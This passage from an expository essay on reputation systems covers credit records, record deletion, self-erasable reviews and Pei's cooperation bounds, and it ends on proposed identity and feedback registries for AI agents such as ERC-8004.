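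In practice, the punishment then lasts three periods. Borrowers with two periods left are now in the same position as the borrower who had one period left, so lenders start lending to them as well. The same reasoning keeps shortening the punishment until there is none. Borrowers then have no reason to repay, so lenders stop lending to anyone. Bhaskar and Thomas prove this for all equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs.

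A vaguer record can prevent the collapse. Suppose lenders see only a mark on any borrower who has defaulted in the last four periods. Borrowers who defaulted recently already face a long exclusion, so another default adds little to it. If only borrowers in their last period of exclusion would repay, and marked borrowers are spread evenly across the four periods, a loan to a marked borrower is repaid 25% of the time. A lender who earns $20 on a repaid $100 loan and loses $100 on a default needs a repayment rate above 83% to profit. It therefore refuses every marked borrower, and the threat of exclusion gives the others a reason to repay. If loans are very profitable, the mark may have to last longer to deter lenders from lending to marked borrowers.

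Old records can also mislead because people and companies change. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) studies sellers who switch at random between good and bad quality. Suppose a good product is worth $3, a bad one is worth nothing, and each costs the seller $1. If 30% of sellers are good, a product from an unknown seller is worth 90 cents on average, less than the $1 cost, so nobody buys it.

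With permanent records, this market eventually shuts down. Every seller turns bad at some point and gets a negative review. The chance that a seller has become good again rises over time but never exceeds 30%, so buyers never buy from it again.

Deleting records after a while can keep the market open. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sellers have a negative record and only 20 of those are good again. The other 800 include 280 good sellers, or 35%, so their products are worth $1.05 on average. Buyers will try them, including sellers whose negative records have expired. But if positive records let buyers pick out 100 good sellers, only 180 of the remaining 700 are good. Their products are worth 77 cents on average, so sellers without a record can't sell anything.

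Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that when average quality is low, platforms should delete positive records quickly and keep negative ones for longer. They note that Elul and Gottardi, whose model lets borrowers choose how much effort to make, recommend erasing records of defaults and keeping records of successful repayments forever. The right policy therefore depends on whether the main problem is identifying good sellers or getting people to make an effort.

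Deletion can also weaken deterrence. In Li and Lukyanov's model, a mark affects only one later encounter, so it has little time to become outdated. With their earlier payoffs and 60% of agents honest, all strategic newcomers can cooperate in equilibrium only if the platform clears at most 11% of marks before that encounter. If it clears every mark, they all defect.

A platform can delete only its own copy of a record. Deletion can therefore create a new information asymmetry, because anyone who saved the record earlier will know more than those who rely on the platform.

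### When agents choose what to show

PokerStars let its players decide whether ranking sites could publish their profits. A player could transfer three cents to permit it, or one cent to be left out of the rankings. Sellers on review sites sometimes control their records unofficially by paying customers to remove bad reviews. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) cites a study in which only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied.

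In Pei's model, players meet new partners at random, and each action produces a signal, such as a review. A player can erase a signal about itself but can't invent one. Partners see the remaining signals, but not how many times the player has acted or when each signal appeared. If partners knew that a seller had made ten sales but saw only eight reviews, they could treat the two missing reviews as a warning.

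Pei proves that cooperation almost disappears if players stay in the market long enough, even though only a player who has cooperated often can show many good reviews. A player can keep its current record by erasing every new review, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves those prospects enough to outweigh what it gives up by cooperating. Because its prospects can improve only so far, each player has a reason to cooperate only a limited number of times.

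If s is the chance of staying for another round and β is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, the share of cooperative actions is at most

(1 − s) ÷ (1 − sβ) × sβ × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) ÷ c

Here c is the least a player's payoff can fall from cooperating instead of defecting. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, is 1, and l, the gain from defecting on a defector, is 0.5. Payoffs range from −0.5 to 2, and c is 0.5. If β is 0.9, players who stay for an average of 100 rounds cooperate at most 41% of the time. The limit falls to 4.5% for an average of 1,000 rounds and 0.45% for 10,000.

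Players who leave almost immediately have no reason to cooperate either, because they have too little future play to benefit from it. Between these extremes, some cooperation can last if the players' actions are substitutes, meaning g is larger than l. Pei divides players into juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Seniors always defect. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to become seniors.

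In the same game, a junior pays 0.5 to cooperate with a senior, and afterwards earns 2 from every junior it meets. The longer players stay, the fewer juniors there are. If juniors cooperate only with seniors, the later benefit of becoming a senior depends on the average stay as follows:

| Average stay | Share of juniors | Value of being a senior | Worth paying 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 11% | 0.95 | Yes |
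| 27 rounds | 4% | 0.50 | Just |
| 100 rounds | 1% | 0.17 | No |

Even when this arrangement works, it produces little cooperation because each player cooperates only once. Pei also shows that no arrangement can bring cooperation close to 100% if either group can erase its signals, however long players stay.

If l is at least as large as g, the actions are complements, and no cooperation survives in equilibria that withstand small random changes in payoffs. To reward seniors, juniors would have to treat them better than they treat other juniors. But seniors always defect, and a junior gives up at least as much by cooperating with someone sure to defect as by cooperating with anyone else. A junior willing to cooperate with seniors would therefore cooperate with everyone, so becoming a senior would bring no advantage. Heller and Mohlin found instead that cooperation could last when l was larger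 than g; the results differ because their players couldn't edit their records.

Pei suggests that platforms show only recent ratings, such as those from the last six months. Good ratings then expire, so an agent has to keep earning new ones. Showing the last 20 ratings doesn't work, because an agent with 20 good ones can keep them by erasing whatever comes next. Making erasure slightly costly, for example by making sellers pay a small bribe, doesn't solve the problem either.

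### Identifiers and registries for AI agents

A platform can enforce rules about an agent's record only if it can tell which actions belong to the same agent. *VET Your Agent* proposes identity documents that would help with this. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain from August 2025, also includes a reputation system. It defines public registries for agents' identities, for feedback from their clients, and for checks of their work by others.

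Clients can withdraw feedback under ERC-8004, but the blockchain keeps the original entry. An agent that pays a client to withdraw a bad rating therefore leaves a trace, unlike the players in Pei's model, though it can avoid this by paying the client not to post the rating at all. The standard also acknowledges that someone could register many fake agents to inflate ratings. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments mostly coped with false praise, but it came from only two attackers.

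Others can already read some agents' records, as in the *MINDGAMES* competition and the company experiment *Project Deal*. But in both, the organisers controlled the records and the agents' owners had little reason to tamper with them.

Friedman and Resnick's idea of one name per person is hard to apply to agents. If each agent gets its own permanent name, an owner can start a new agent after every fraud. Giving each owner only one name prevents this, but then the agent that books the owner's flights shares a record with the one that haggles over a car. Sellers could use that shared record to estimate what the owner can afford.

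An agent can also keep its name while the model behind it changes, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Allouah and colleagues' shopping tests. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model offers a way to discount old records in such cases. If a share μ of agents are good, and replacements happen at random at an average rate of φ a year, the chance that an agent is good after t years is

μ + (π₀ − μ) × e^(−φt)

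where π₀ is the chance that it was good at the start. Suppose 30% of agents are good and owners replace the model twice a year on average. An agent that was certainly good has a 56% chance of being good six months later, and a 39% chance after a year.

A registry could do better by recording each change of model, so that readers discount only the evidence from before the change. But if an announced change cleared an agent's record, an owner could announce one after every fraud. Changing the model would then hide past behaviour just as changing the agent's name would, and other agents would have to distrust a newly updated agent as much as a newcomer.
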